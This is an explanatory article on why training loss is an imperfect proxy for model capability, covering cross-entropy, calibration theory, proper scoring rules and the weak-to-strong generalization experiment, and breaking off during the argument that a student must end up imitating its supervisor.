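# Weak-to-Strong Training and the Limits of Loss as a Measure of Capability

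## What a training loss measures and what a developer wants

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its parameters to lower a *loss*, a number that scores the model's errors on a set of examples. For a language model, the errors are poor predictions of the next piece of text. Few people want a model for those predictions. They want it to answer questions or write working code, and developers rely on such skills emerging as the loss falls. The performance people want is the *target*, and the loss is a *proxy* for it, a quantity that developers measure or optimize in the target's place. The two usually improve together, but one can improve without the other. In weak-to-strong training, where a capable model learns from a less capable model's labels, developers even know beforehand that they don't want the model to fit the labels perfectly.

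In *LaBraM at Scale* (November 2026), a team from two Shanghai universities and Microsoft Research Asia trained ten models on large collections of electroencephalography (EEG) data, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity made through electrodes on the scalp. The loss of one 46-million-parameter model, Atom-L, fell from 6.214 to 6.079 between epochs 29 and 49 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The team took the saved copy of the model, or *checkpoint*, from each of those two epochs and trained it further on 23 classification tasks, such as telling sleep stages apart. Mean balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, fell from 59.05% with the earlier checkpoint to 57.07% with the later one.

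The two-point drop probably overstates the harm. The team evaluated five checkpoints, which scored 57.98, 57.86, 59.05, 56.79 and 57.07, and the comparison starts from the best of them. After the highest of several noisy scores, later ones tend to be lower even when nothing has changed. Scores on single tasks also vary widely. A two-way task with recordings from only 31 people fell from 55.48% to 37.12%, well below chance, and that task alone accounts for 0.8 of the two points. Scores improved on nine of the 23 tasks. It is safer to conclude that forty epochs of training after the first evaluated checkpoint produced no visible improvement in the skill. Like Atom-L, a second model in the study, Molecule-L, scored about two points lower as its loss fell, with declines on 16 tasks.

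### Cross-entropy, perplexity and bits per byte

Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The usual loss, *cross-entropy*, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

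Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. In general, cross-entropy compares two distributions, $H(p,q) = -\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)$. As *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) explains, each position in a text has only one true token, so $p$ is 1 for that token and 0 for all others, and only that token's term remains in the sum.

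Take the three-token sentence "Snow is cold", with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability given | Loss in nats ($-\ln p$) | Loss in bits ($-\log_2 p$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1/8 | 2.079 | 3 |
| is | 1/2 | 0.693 | 1 |
| cold | 1/4 | 1.386 | 2 |

The total is 4.159 nats, or 6 bits, and the cross-entropy is a third of that: 1.386 nats per token, or 2 bits.

*Perplexity* is the exponential of the cross-entropy in nats. Here it is $e^{1.386} = 4$, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that perplexity is 1 for a perfect model, infinite for a model that gives the true token zero probability, and equal to the vocabulary size for a model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary.

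Both numbers depend on how the tokenizer, the program that splits the text, does its work. If it had kept "Snow is" as one token, the total would have been divided by two instead of three. *Bits per byte* divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every tokenizer:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss in nats}}{\text{bytes}\times\ln 2} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}\times\text{bits per token}$$

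"Snow is cold" has 12 bytes with its spaces, so the model needs 6/12 = 0.5 bits per byte. This measure depends partly on the tokenizer, as Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) showed in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, although *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends it as independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo considered untrained models that spread probability evenly over $V$ tokens and so need $\log_2 V$ bits per token. A larger vocabulary raises the number of bits per token and lowers the number of tokens per byte, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, these untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The choice of tokenizer therefore gives one model an advantage when the models being compared use different tokenizers, but it doesn't affect comparisons between models that share one.

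The EEG loss needs still more care, because only its fall within one run is meaningful. Jiang, Zhao and Lu (2024), in *Large Brain Model for Learning Generic Representations with Tremendous EEG Data*, designed it by analogy with text. A separate network assigns each short patch of signal a code from a learned codebook. The model is given the recording with some patches hidden and predicts their codes. It then does the same with the hidden and visible patches swapped, and the loss adds the two cross-entropies. A value of 6.079 therefore can't be compared with a language model's loss. It can't be compared with Molecule-L's either, because the 2026 team trained a separate codebook for each collection.

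Since the loss is an average, it can also fall because the model predicts better in places that don't matter to the target. Suppose a developer wants the model to complete "Snow is". Doubling the probability of "cold" lowers the total loss by one bit. Doubling the probability of "Snow" lowers it by the same amount but doesn't improve the completion. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained models that predict text byte by byte and found that many bytes had almost no loss, while the large losses clustered near the boundaries of local units of text. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models fit text from many sources, warns that frequent strings can dominate both perplexity and bits per byte and hide differences elsewhere.

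### What each stage of training optimizes

The first stage, *pretraining*, lowers the model's cross-entropy across all the tokens in a huge body of text. The model gains most of its knowledge in this stage.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model on prompts paired with good responses. The formula stays the same, but developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the loss measures only the probability the model assigns to the given response. For models that reason at length, the responses are often worked solutions written by a stronger model, as Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) describe in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*.

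*Reinforcement learning* has no given response to imitate. The model writes its own answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, something scores them, and training raises the expected reward:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

The reward $r$ may come from a program that checks the answer or from a second model that has learned to predict human preferences. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together make up *post-training*. A model's pretraining loss is thus measured before most of the steps that shape its final behavior. The EEG scores likewise came after a second round of training, whose effects the pretraining loss does not reflect.

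### From the loss to performance in use

Several steps separate the number that training lowers from what a developer wants. *Training loss* is the loss on the examples that the model learns from. *Validation loss* is the same quantity on examples held out from training. A *benchmark score* is the share of test tasks that the model gets right, and *performance in use* is how well it does the job for the people who rely on it. A developer who stops a run because its training loss is low enough is assuming that the validation loss, benchmark score and performance in use will be good enough too.

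The link from validation loss to benchmark score is weaker than it looks, because the two numbers depend on different things even when computed on the same text. On a multiple-choice question, accuracy depends only on which listed option the model gives the highest probability. The cross-entropy of the right answer also depends on how much probability the model gives to the listed options as a group, rather than to other text. Schaeffer and Koyejo measured both parts on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, using an untrained model. The cross-entropy of the right answers averaged about 135 bits, of which 95.5 came from giving a listed option and only 40 from choosing among them. They then took trained models that differed only in the tokenizer and what follows from it, and correlated bits per byte on four benchmarks with the scores on those benchmarks. A useful proxy should give a strongly negative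 correlation, but the correlations ranged from +0.02 to −0.30.

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned models on four datasets from real customers and graded the output with an automated judge that the customers had validated. For a given model, dataset and training recipe, lower validation loss went with better grades, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. This relation did not hold across model families. The setting favored loss as a measure, because the team had revised every training example until it passed the customer's evaluation, so imitating the examples was almost the same task as producing output the judge would grade well.

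### Overfitting is a separate problem

A model *overfits* when its training loss keeps falling while its validation loss rises, because it is memorizing its examples. The standard remedy is to stop training when the validation loss starts to rise. This relies on validation loss tracking the target, which is the assumption in question here. Either loss can fall while performance on the target gets worse, or rise while it improves.

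Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with a fixed budget of 51,200 updates. One pass over 51,200 worked solutions led to 17% average accuracy on three hard reasoning benchmarks, while 32 passes over 1,600 solutions led to 39%. With so much repetition, the training loss approached zero and the validation loss rose substantially, so the better model was badly overfitted by the textbook test. Part of the accuracy gap arose because the single-pass model finished only 24% of its answers before the length limit, against about 89% for the 32-pass model, and an unfinished answer can't be right. Ending an answer takes one token among thousands, so learning to do it barely changes the average loss.

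Something similar happens in pretraining. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports ordinary language models whose benchmark scores kept improving after validation loss had begun to rise. To see how this can happen, suppose a model's loss is 2 nats on the right option and 1.8 on the best wrong one, so it answers wrongly. If those losses later rise to 3 and 4 nats, the model answers correctly, even though its loss on the right option has gone up by half.

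Overfitting can still do harm. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, validation loss began to rise after about two epochs, the judged quality stopped improving, and the models got worse at following general instructions. Repetition evidently has different effects when training on long reasoning solutions than when training on customer tasks. The losses reported for the EEG models are training losses, and Atom-L had gone through its recordings dozens of times. Overfitting may well partly explain the EEG results, and a held-out loss might have given some warning.

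### Why developers use loss anyway

The loss takes little compute to measure. Training computes it at every step, and a validation loss takes one pass over held-out text. By contrast, the competition-mathematics test that Kopiczko and colleagues used took 16 answers per problem, each up to 30,000 tokens long.

The loss is also smooth. If the probability of a right answer doubles from 1% to 2%, the loss on a one-token answer drops by 0.69 nats, while accuracy may not change. Small models all score near chance on hard benchmarks, so accuracy can't distinguish them. *The COUNT* (2026), a study of small language models, used bits per byte on the reference answers to 74 sets of tasks as its main measure, on the grounds that right-or-wrong scores are noisier.

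And the loss falls predictably with scale. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the standard form of this *scaling law*:

$$\mathcal{L}(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

Here $p$ is the number of parameters, $d$ is the amount of data, and $\epsilon$ is the loss that remains however large both become. The other letters are constants fitted to past training runs. A developer can fit the curve on small models and estimate the loss of a large one before training it. The law held in models with as few as 4 million parameters, but the curve could not be estimated reliably with 16 combinations of training settings per size, and an accurate estimate took 256. Benchmark scores are much less predictable. The same paper cites an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

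### Three questions about a loss

"Does loss predict capability?" can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about it are often answering different ones.

A developer may want to use a model's loss to judge the *level* of its skills, meaning roughly how good they are. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of different sizes, trained with several ways of stretching a limited supply of data. The downstream results of all the runs fell on a single curve when plotted against validation bits per byte, so within that family of runs, a developer could tell roughly how good a model's skills were from its loss.

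Another is about *ranking*, or whether the model with the lower loss is the better of two. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) ranked models by their loss on generic web text and compared the order with their order on reasoning tasks. The rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A combination of other measurements, such as how often a model agrees with an expert's text on rare tokens, reached 0.81. This is consistent with the single curve, because a curve can fit well over a wide range of losses and still be useless for choosing between two models that sit close together on it. Models with different origins also may not share a curve. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), all seven models trained with altered copies of the data had lower loss and higher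 mean accuracy than the baseline, but ranking them by loss gave a different order from ranking them by accuracy. The individual benchmarks were too noisy at that scale to settle fine differences, though.

The last question, about *further optimization*, is whether the target will still improve if training lowers this model's loss further. For Atom-L it did not, but that result is only weak evidence about level. In the same EEG study, larger models did better than the smallest ones after full fine-tuning in all three data collections, with the third size ahead of the smallest by 1.6 to 2.7 points. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that more parameters, data or computing power reliably lowered the pretraining loss of models trained on chemical data, but the benefit varied widely from one task to the next. It suggests testing candidate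 checkpoints on a small held-out set from the task itself, which takes more work than reading off the loss but measures something much closer to what the developer wants.

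## When a lower loss guarantees better performance

In the early 2000s, statisticians worked out conditions under which a low enough loss guarantees that a classification model is accurate. Their results explain why training on cross-entropy works as often as it does, and why a developer can't determine a model's accuracy from its loss alone.

### Why training lowers a substitute for accuracy

Training a model directly on accuracy is difficult. Training makes small changes to the parameters in whichever direction lowers the loss, but a small change usually leaves every answer as it was. The error rate stays flat until an answer changes, and then it jumps, so it gives training no direction to follow. Even for fairly simple kinds of model, finding the parameters with the fewest errors is often computationally intractable.

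Training therefore lowers a *surrogate loss*, a function that is easier to minimize and that developers hope will bring the error rate down with it. Take a task with two labels, +1 and −1. The model gives each input $x$ a score $f(x)$ and answers with the score's sign. If the true label is $y$, the product $m = y f(x)$, called the *margin*, is positive when the answer is right. The error is a step: 1 if $m \le 0$, and 0 otherwise. Common surrogates replace the step with a slope:

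| Surrogate | Formula | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ | Logistic regression, neural networks |
| Hinge loss | $\max(1-m,\,0)$ | Support vector machines |
| Exponential loss | $e^{-m}$ | AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers |

The logistic loss is cross-entropy written in terms of the model's score $f(x)$. If the model assigns the label +1 a probability of $1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$, the logistic loss equals the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true label.

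### Classification calibration

A surrogate loss could be lowest for a model that answers wrongly. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) shows exactly when this can't happen.

Consider a single input whose label is +1 with probability $p$. (The same input can have different labels, just as "Snow is" can have different next words.) If the loss is $\phi(m)$, a score $s$ has the expected loss

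$$C_p(s) = p\,\phi(s) + (1-p)\,\phi(-s)$$

The most accurate answer is +1 when $p$ is above one half and −1 when it is below. A loss is *classification-calibrated* if, for every $p$ other than one half, the expected loss of scores with the wrong sign can't get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible expected loss. A score of zero counts as having the wrong sign, because it corresponds to neither answer.

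There is a simple test for convex losses, which curve upward like a bowl. The loss must have a derivative at zero, and that derivative must be negative, so that moving the score toward the right answer lowers the loss. Bartlett and colleagues show why a kink at zero matters with a loss equal to $e^{-2m}$ for wrong answers and $e^{-m}$ for right ones. This loss is convex and always decreasing, but it fails the test because its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. Suppose the label is +1 with probability 0.6. Raising the score slightly above zero reduces the expected loss by 0.6 per unit through the +1 case but increases it by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 per unit through the −1 case. Lowering the score below zero also increases the expected loss, so the best score is exactly zero. The same is true whenever the probability is between one third and two thirds. A model could therefore minimize this loss perfectly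 and still score every question in that range at zero, which favors neither label.

The three losses in the table all pass. For any loss, Bartlett and colleagues proved that

$$\psi\big(R(f) - R^*\big) \le R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*$$

Here $R(f)$ is the model's error rate and $R^*$ is the lowest error rate any classifier could have. $R_\phi(f)$ and $R_\phi^*$ are the same quantities for the surrogate loss. The *excess error* is $R(f) - R^*$, and the *excess loss* is $R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*$. The function $\psi$ depends only on the choice of surrogate, and if the surrogate is calibrated, $\psi$ is zero only at zero. So as the excess loss approaches zero, the excess error does too, for any distribution of data. If the surrogate isn't calibrated, there is some distribution on which the loss can approach its minimum without the error rate approaching its own.

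The definitions contain two implicit conditions. The averages are over the whole data distribution, so a low loss on the training examples isn't enough. The minima are over all measurable functions, meaning practically every conceivable rule for assigning scores, including rules that no actual model could express. The theorem sets aside errors from small samples and limited models to isolate the error that comes from the surrogate itself.

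### How much error a given excess loss allows

For cross-entropy, a short argument gives the size of the guarantee with any number of possible answers. Let $p(y)$ be the true probability of answer $y$ to some input and $q(y)$ the model's. The excess loss on that input is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far $q$ is from $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

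Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much the probabilities themselves can differ when the divergence is small:

$$\sum_y |p(y)-q(y)| \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Now let $y^*$ be the answer that is truly most probable and $\hat y$ the answer that the model picks. By picking $\hat y$, the model raises its chance of error by $p(y^*) - p(\hat y)$. It picked $\hat y$ because $q(\hat y) \ge q(y^*)$, so adding $q(\hat y) - q(y^*)$ can only make this quantity larger:

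$$p(y^*) - p(\hat y) \le \big[p(y^*) - q(y^*)\big] + \big[q(\hat y) - p(\hat y)\big] \le \sum_y |p(y)-q(y)|$$

Pinsker's inequality bounds the right-hand side. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so the result also holds on average over all inputs:

$$\text{excess error} \le \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss in nats}}$$

*Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) is about choosing treatments for individual patients. It includes the same bound for the two-label logistic loss, with an extra factor because some outcomes are given more weight than others.

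The square root makes the guarantee weak until the loss is very close to its minimum:

| Excess loss (nats) | Largest possible excess error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 percentage points |
| 0.02 | 20 percentage points |
| 0.005 | 10 percentage points |
| 0.00005 | 1 percentage point |

Even an excess loss of 0.02 nats can lower accuracy by 20 percentage points. Suppose every input has a 60% chance of being labeled +1, and the model assigns +1 a probability of 49.9%. Its excess loss is about 0.02 nats, but it always predicts −1, so it is right 40% of the time, while the best classifier is right 60% of the time.

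Language models train on cross-entropy, and a better proof could not remove the square root from its bound. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) proves that the square root is the exact rate near zero for the smooth losses in common use. With the hinge loss, the excess error is never more than the excess loss, but the best scores are +1 and −1, so they contain no information about how probable an answer is. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (2025) describes specially built losses that are smooth and convex and still have a bound proportional to the excess loss, which earlier work had suggested was impossible.

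Clear-cut questions help much more. Bartlett and colleagues showed that the bound tightens when the two labels are rarely close to equally likely. If the likelier label always has a probability of at least 90%, picking the wrong one adds at least 0.368 nats of excess loss. An average excess loss of 0.02 nats then allows at most 4.3 percentage points of excess error, instead of 20. The loss should therefore be a better guide to accuracy in arithmetic than in guessing the next word of a novel.

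### The same data and correct labels

The bound applies only when loss and error are measured on the same distribution of inputs. An average excess loss of 0.02 nats might come from an excess of 2 nats on one input in a hundred and none on the others. If people mostly use the model on those rare inputs, the bound does not limit its error rate.

In a small experiment, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, found that lower loss did not always go with better performance. They trained a model to say whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, using strings of up to 16 bits, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, the correlation between the checkpoints' loss and their score was −0.94, close to the ideal of −1. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the checkpoint with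 the best score had one of the worst losses. This is a severe test, since models of this type are known to fail at this task on longer strings, but the loss on short strings did not reveal the problem.

The guarantee also depends on the labels. In the derivation, $p$ is the distribution of the labels in the data, whatever their source. If a weaker model supplied them, an excess loss of zero guarantees agreement with that model, including where it is wrong.

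### A loss near its minimum

The model with the lower loss doesn't necessarily make fewer errors, although people often take the theorem to mean that it does. For example, suppose ten questions all have the true label 1, and a model answers 1 whenever it gives that label a probability above one half.

| | Probability given to label 1 | Accuracy | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.51 on all ten items | 100% | 0.673 |
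| Model B | 0.99 on eight items, 0.40 on two | 80% | 0.191 |

Model B has less than a third of model A's loss but gets two more answers wrong. B's loss is low because B is nearly certain of the right answer on eight items, but accuracy doesn't measure how certain a model is. On the other two items, the loss depends little on whether B's probability for the right answer is above or below one half, which determines whether B gets them right.

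These results are consistent with the theorem. The labels here are certain, so the lowest possible loss is zero and every wrong answer has a loss of at least $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. Dividing each model's average loss by 0.693 gives an upper bound on its error rate, which is 97% for A and 28% for B. The bound is lower for B even though the actual error rate rises from zero for A to 20% for B. A guarantee of this kind limits how bad one model can be, but it can't show which of two models is better until the bound is close to zero.

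Veličković and colleagues studied the same trade in general, for a model that is equally confident in all its answers to two-way questions. With confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

A model that is 60% confident and right 90% of the time has a loss of 0.551. One that is 90% confident and right 80% of the time has a loss of 0.545, so a developer choosing by loss would pick the less accurate model. A third model that is 99.9% confident and right 91% of the time has a loss of 0.623, so the developer would reject it even though it is the most accurate of the three.

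Among language models built in the same way, loss falls without a gain in performance less often than the examples might suggest. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, measured how often the correct token was the model's first choice in 24 models from four families. That share improved with model size along a power law about as regular as the one for loss, and with a similar exponent. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) offers a reason. It splits cross-entropy into one part that depends on how the correct token ranks and two that reflect the model's confidence. Across 32 models, only the ranking part fell reliably with size. If that is right, a family's loss falls as its models grow because they rank tokens better. The ranking part also makes up a smaller share of the loss in larger models, so a small difference in loss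 between two large models with different training recipes could come from confidence alone.

### Accuracy on single predictions

The bound applies to a single choice, but a language model's answer may run to a thousand tokens, and excess loss adds up across them. An excess of 0.02 nats per token comes to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens, well above the half a nat at which the guarantee for the whole answer disappears.

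Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give an extreme case. They wrote about images, but the argument carries over to text. Take a good model $g$ and a model $n$ that produces noise, and build a third that flips a weighted coin before each text. It copies $g$ 1% of the time and outputs noise the other 99%. The probability it gives to any text $x$ is

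$$r(x) = 0.01\,g(x) + 0.99\,n(x) \ge 0.01\,g(x)$$

Taking negative logarithms shows that the model's loss on the text exceeds the good model's by at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. Over 1,000 tokens, this is at most 0.0046 nats per token. A developer could easily miss that difference, even though 99 of every 100 texts the model writes are garbage.

The model can predict very well even though it writes very badly. When it reads a real text, the first few tokens make it overwhelmingly likely that the text isn't noise, and from then on its predictions are almost identical to the good model's. Nearly all of the 4.6 nats of extra loss therefore comes at the start. When the model writes its own text, the coin flip at the start usually selects noise, and there is no real text to correct it.

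Theis and colleagues did not conclude that the loss is simply wrong about such a model. It would classify images or fill in missing pixels nearly as well as the good one, because the real part of the image shows which component to trust. By the same reasoning, a language model of this kind would respond sensibly to a reasonably long prompt. The example is also artificial, since nobody trains a model to choose at random between a good component and a bad one. It proves that a low loss per token can't by itself guarantee good writing, but it doesn't show that low-loss models tend to write badly.

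A theorem by Veličković and colleagues comes closer to real systems because it covers a wide class of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Suppose such a model can confidently copy any length of an endless string of bits. If one bit of a long enough piece is changed, the model's output barely moves, because the change is such a small part of the input. The model therefore writes out the original string and gets the changed bit wrong. The copy fails, but the loss from that one bit, averaged over the whole string, shrinks toward zero as the string grows. The team tested this on Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, with a long row of zeros and the same row ending in a one. The results were noisy, but as predicted, the losses on the two strings converged while the chance of copying the second one correctly collapsed.

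### Proper scoring rules and the case for log loss

Cross-entropy has a strong defense, and it starts from the observation that accuracy is a rather crude thing to want. A *scoring rule* is a penalty for a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, recount, the subject began in meteorology, where Brier looked in 1950 for a penalty that a dishonest forecaster couldn't play. The solution is a *proper* rule, under which no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true probabilities. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a higher one. (Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use the same definition with rewards instead of penalties.)

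Log loss is strictly proper, because the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[-\ln q(y)\right] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term is the entropy of $p$, the uncertainty in the outcome, which no forecast can change. The second term is zero only when $q = p$. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected loss of 0.611 nats, against 0.765 for a forecast of 90% and 0.693 for 50%. Accuracy isn't strictly proper, since it gives every forecast above 50% the same score. A penalty equal to the probability placed on the wrong outcome is worse, because the forecaster would do best to forecast a 100% chance of rain.

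True probabilities are useful for any decision, however serious the different mistakes would be. In the ten-question example, someone who acts only on answers with at least 90% confidence could act on eight of model B's answers, all of them correct, and on none of model A's. For that person B is the better model, as its lower loss indicates.

### Why real models do not inherit the guarantee

The defense holds at the exact minimum, but short of it even strictly proper rules can rank models differently. Suppose a model C gives the true label a probability of 0.99 on nine of the ten items and 0.001 on the last. Its log loss is 0.700, worse than model A's 0.673. Under Brier's rule, which squares the difference between forecast and outcome, C does much better, scoring 0.100 to A's 0.240. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements persist even with infinite data. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified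 Forecasts* traces them to wrong models, errors in estimating parameters, and forecasters who have different information. All three plausibly apply to competing language models.

Actual models also can't express every possible rule, so the best rule available may be far from the minimum in the theorem. For example, suppose a classifier can only multiply its one input by a weight and answer with the sign. In 90% of the examples the input is 1 and the label is +1, and in the rest the input is 20 and the label is −1. Any positive weight gets 90% of the answers right. But because the few large inputs dominate the logistic loss, it is lowest, at 0.678, when the weight is about −0.06, and that classifier gets 90% of the answers wrong. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) proves more generally that minimizing a surrogate loss won't necessarily find a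 linear classifier with few errors, even when one exists.

Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, calls the classical guarantee "not relevant" for a restricted family of models and develops bounds that take the family into account. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) proves such a bound for cross-entropy: if a model's loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best in its family, its error rate is within a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the family's best, as long as certain *minimizability gaps* are zero. For the loss, the gap is the difference between the lowest average loss that a single member of the family can achieve and the average if the best member could be chosen separately for each input. In the example with the single weight, the gap is the full 0.678 nats, so this bound gives no guarantee either. Large neural networks are far more flexible than that model, and their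 gaps should be much smaller, but nobody has shown that they are zero.

A weaker guarantee holds for calibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. (Classification calibration, by contrast, is a property of a loss.) Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that minimizing a proper loss doesn't ensure calibration, since logistic regression ends up badly miscalibrated on a simple distribution they construct. But if no simple adjustment of a model's probabilities would lower its loss much, the model must be close to calibrated. Well-trained language models seem to meet this condition. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) readjusted the probabilities of 45 public checkpoints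 and lowered the loss by less than 0.34% each time.

However, a perfectly calibrated model can still lack skill. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues observe that a model is perfectly calibrated if it ignores the text and always predicts each token at its overall frequency. To guarantee accuracy as well, a developer needs to know the excess loss, and therefore the lowest possible loss, which for natural text is the unknown entropy of the language. They estimate this entropy at 0.317 nats per byte for web text from August 2026, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. At about four bytes per token, the width of that range alone is about 0.29 nats per token, and the bound allows 77 points of excess error for an excess loss that large.

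## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In December 2023, a team at OpenAI fine-tuned large language models on labels written by much smaller models, and the large models nearly always became more accurate than the labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) presents the experiment as an analogy for people supervising models more capable than themselves. Developers steer today's models partly through people's judgments of their answers, but if a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, people won't be able to judge it reliably. Nobody can yet run experiments on models that far ahead of their supervisors, so the team used a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the future one.

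Earlier researchers had trained students at least as capable as their teachers, but those students began with random parameters and had access to true labels. The OpenAI students were pretrained and saw only the weak labels. The goal was accuracy on the true labels, but the students' loss measured how well they fitted the weak ones. Since the team had both sets of labels, it could see when a better fit to the weak labels didn't bring higher accuracy on the true ones.

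### How the experiment works

The team took a dataset with known answers and followed these steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on half of the data with the true labels. This model is the *weak supervisor*.
2. Have the supervisor answer the questions in the other half. Its answers, mistakes included, are the *weak labels*.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the *strong student*, on those questions and the weak labels.
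4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the *ceiling*, an estimate of what the large model can do when its labels are right.
5. Test all three models on new questions with true labels.

If the student outperforms the supervisor, that is *weak-to-strong generalization*.

All the language models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. In the first setting, the team turned 22 standard language datasets, on subjects such as ethics and commonsense reasoning, into yes/no questions. The weak labels were the probabilities the supervisor assigned to each answer. In the second, the models had to find the best first move in a chess puzzle. In the third, *reward modeling*, they predicted which of two chatbot responses a human rater had preferred, using data from the training of ChatGPT. The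 team measured only the accuracy of these reward models and did not use the models in reinforcement learning.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues summarize each experiment with the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

All three scores are measured against true labels. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on true labels.

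Suppose there are 100 yes/no test questions. The supervisor answers 60 correctly, the student 80 and the ceiling model 90, so the PGR is (80 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.67. The student's answers might compare with the supervisor's like this:

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Supervisor wrong | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The student agrees with the weak labels on 70 questions, the 55 that both get right and the 15 that both get wrong, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. A perfect imitator would agree on all 100, including the supervisor's 40 mistakes, so it would score 60% and have a PGR of 0. A developer who picked the model that better fit the weak labels would pick the imitator.

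The student can improve on its supervisor only where the two disagree, so on yes/no questions its gain in accuracy can't exceed its rate of disagreement. Disagreement can also lower accuracy. Suppose a second student also agrees with the supervisor on 70 questions, but corrects only 5 of the supervisor's mistakes and gets 25 of the supervisor's right answers wrong. It scores 40%, for a PGR of −0.67, which is half the first student's accuracy at the same rate of agreement with the weak labels.

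PGR also doesn't rank students by accuracy, because it is a share of a gap that depends on each student's own ceiling. In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was right 56.6% of the time, label photographs for two newer networks. One student scored 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. The other was more accurate, at 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 42%.

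### The argument that training must end in imitation

There is a simple argument that this kind of training can't work in the long run. It has four premises:

1. Training lowers only the student's loss on the weak labels.
2. That loss is lowest when the student gives the supervisor's own probabilities on every input.
3. The student is larger than the supervisor, so it is able to reproduce those probabilities.
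4. With enough examples, training finds the lowest loss that the student can reach.

With enough training, a student will therefore copy its supervisor, including its mistakes, and end with a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues accept that this would happen with unlimited data.

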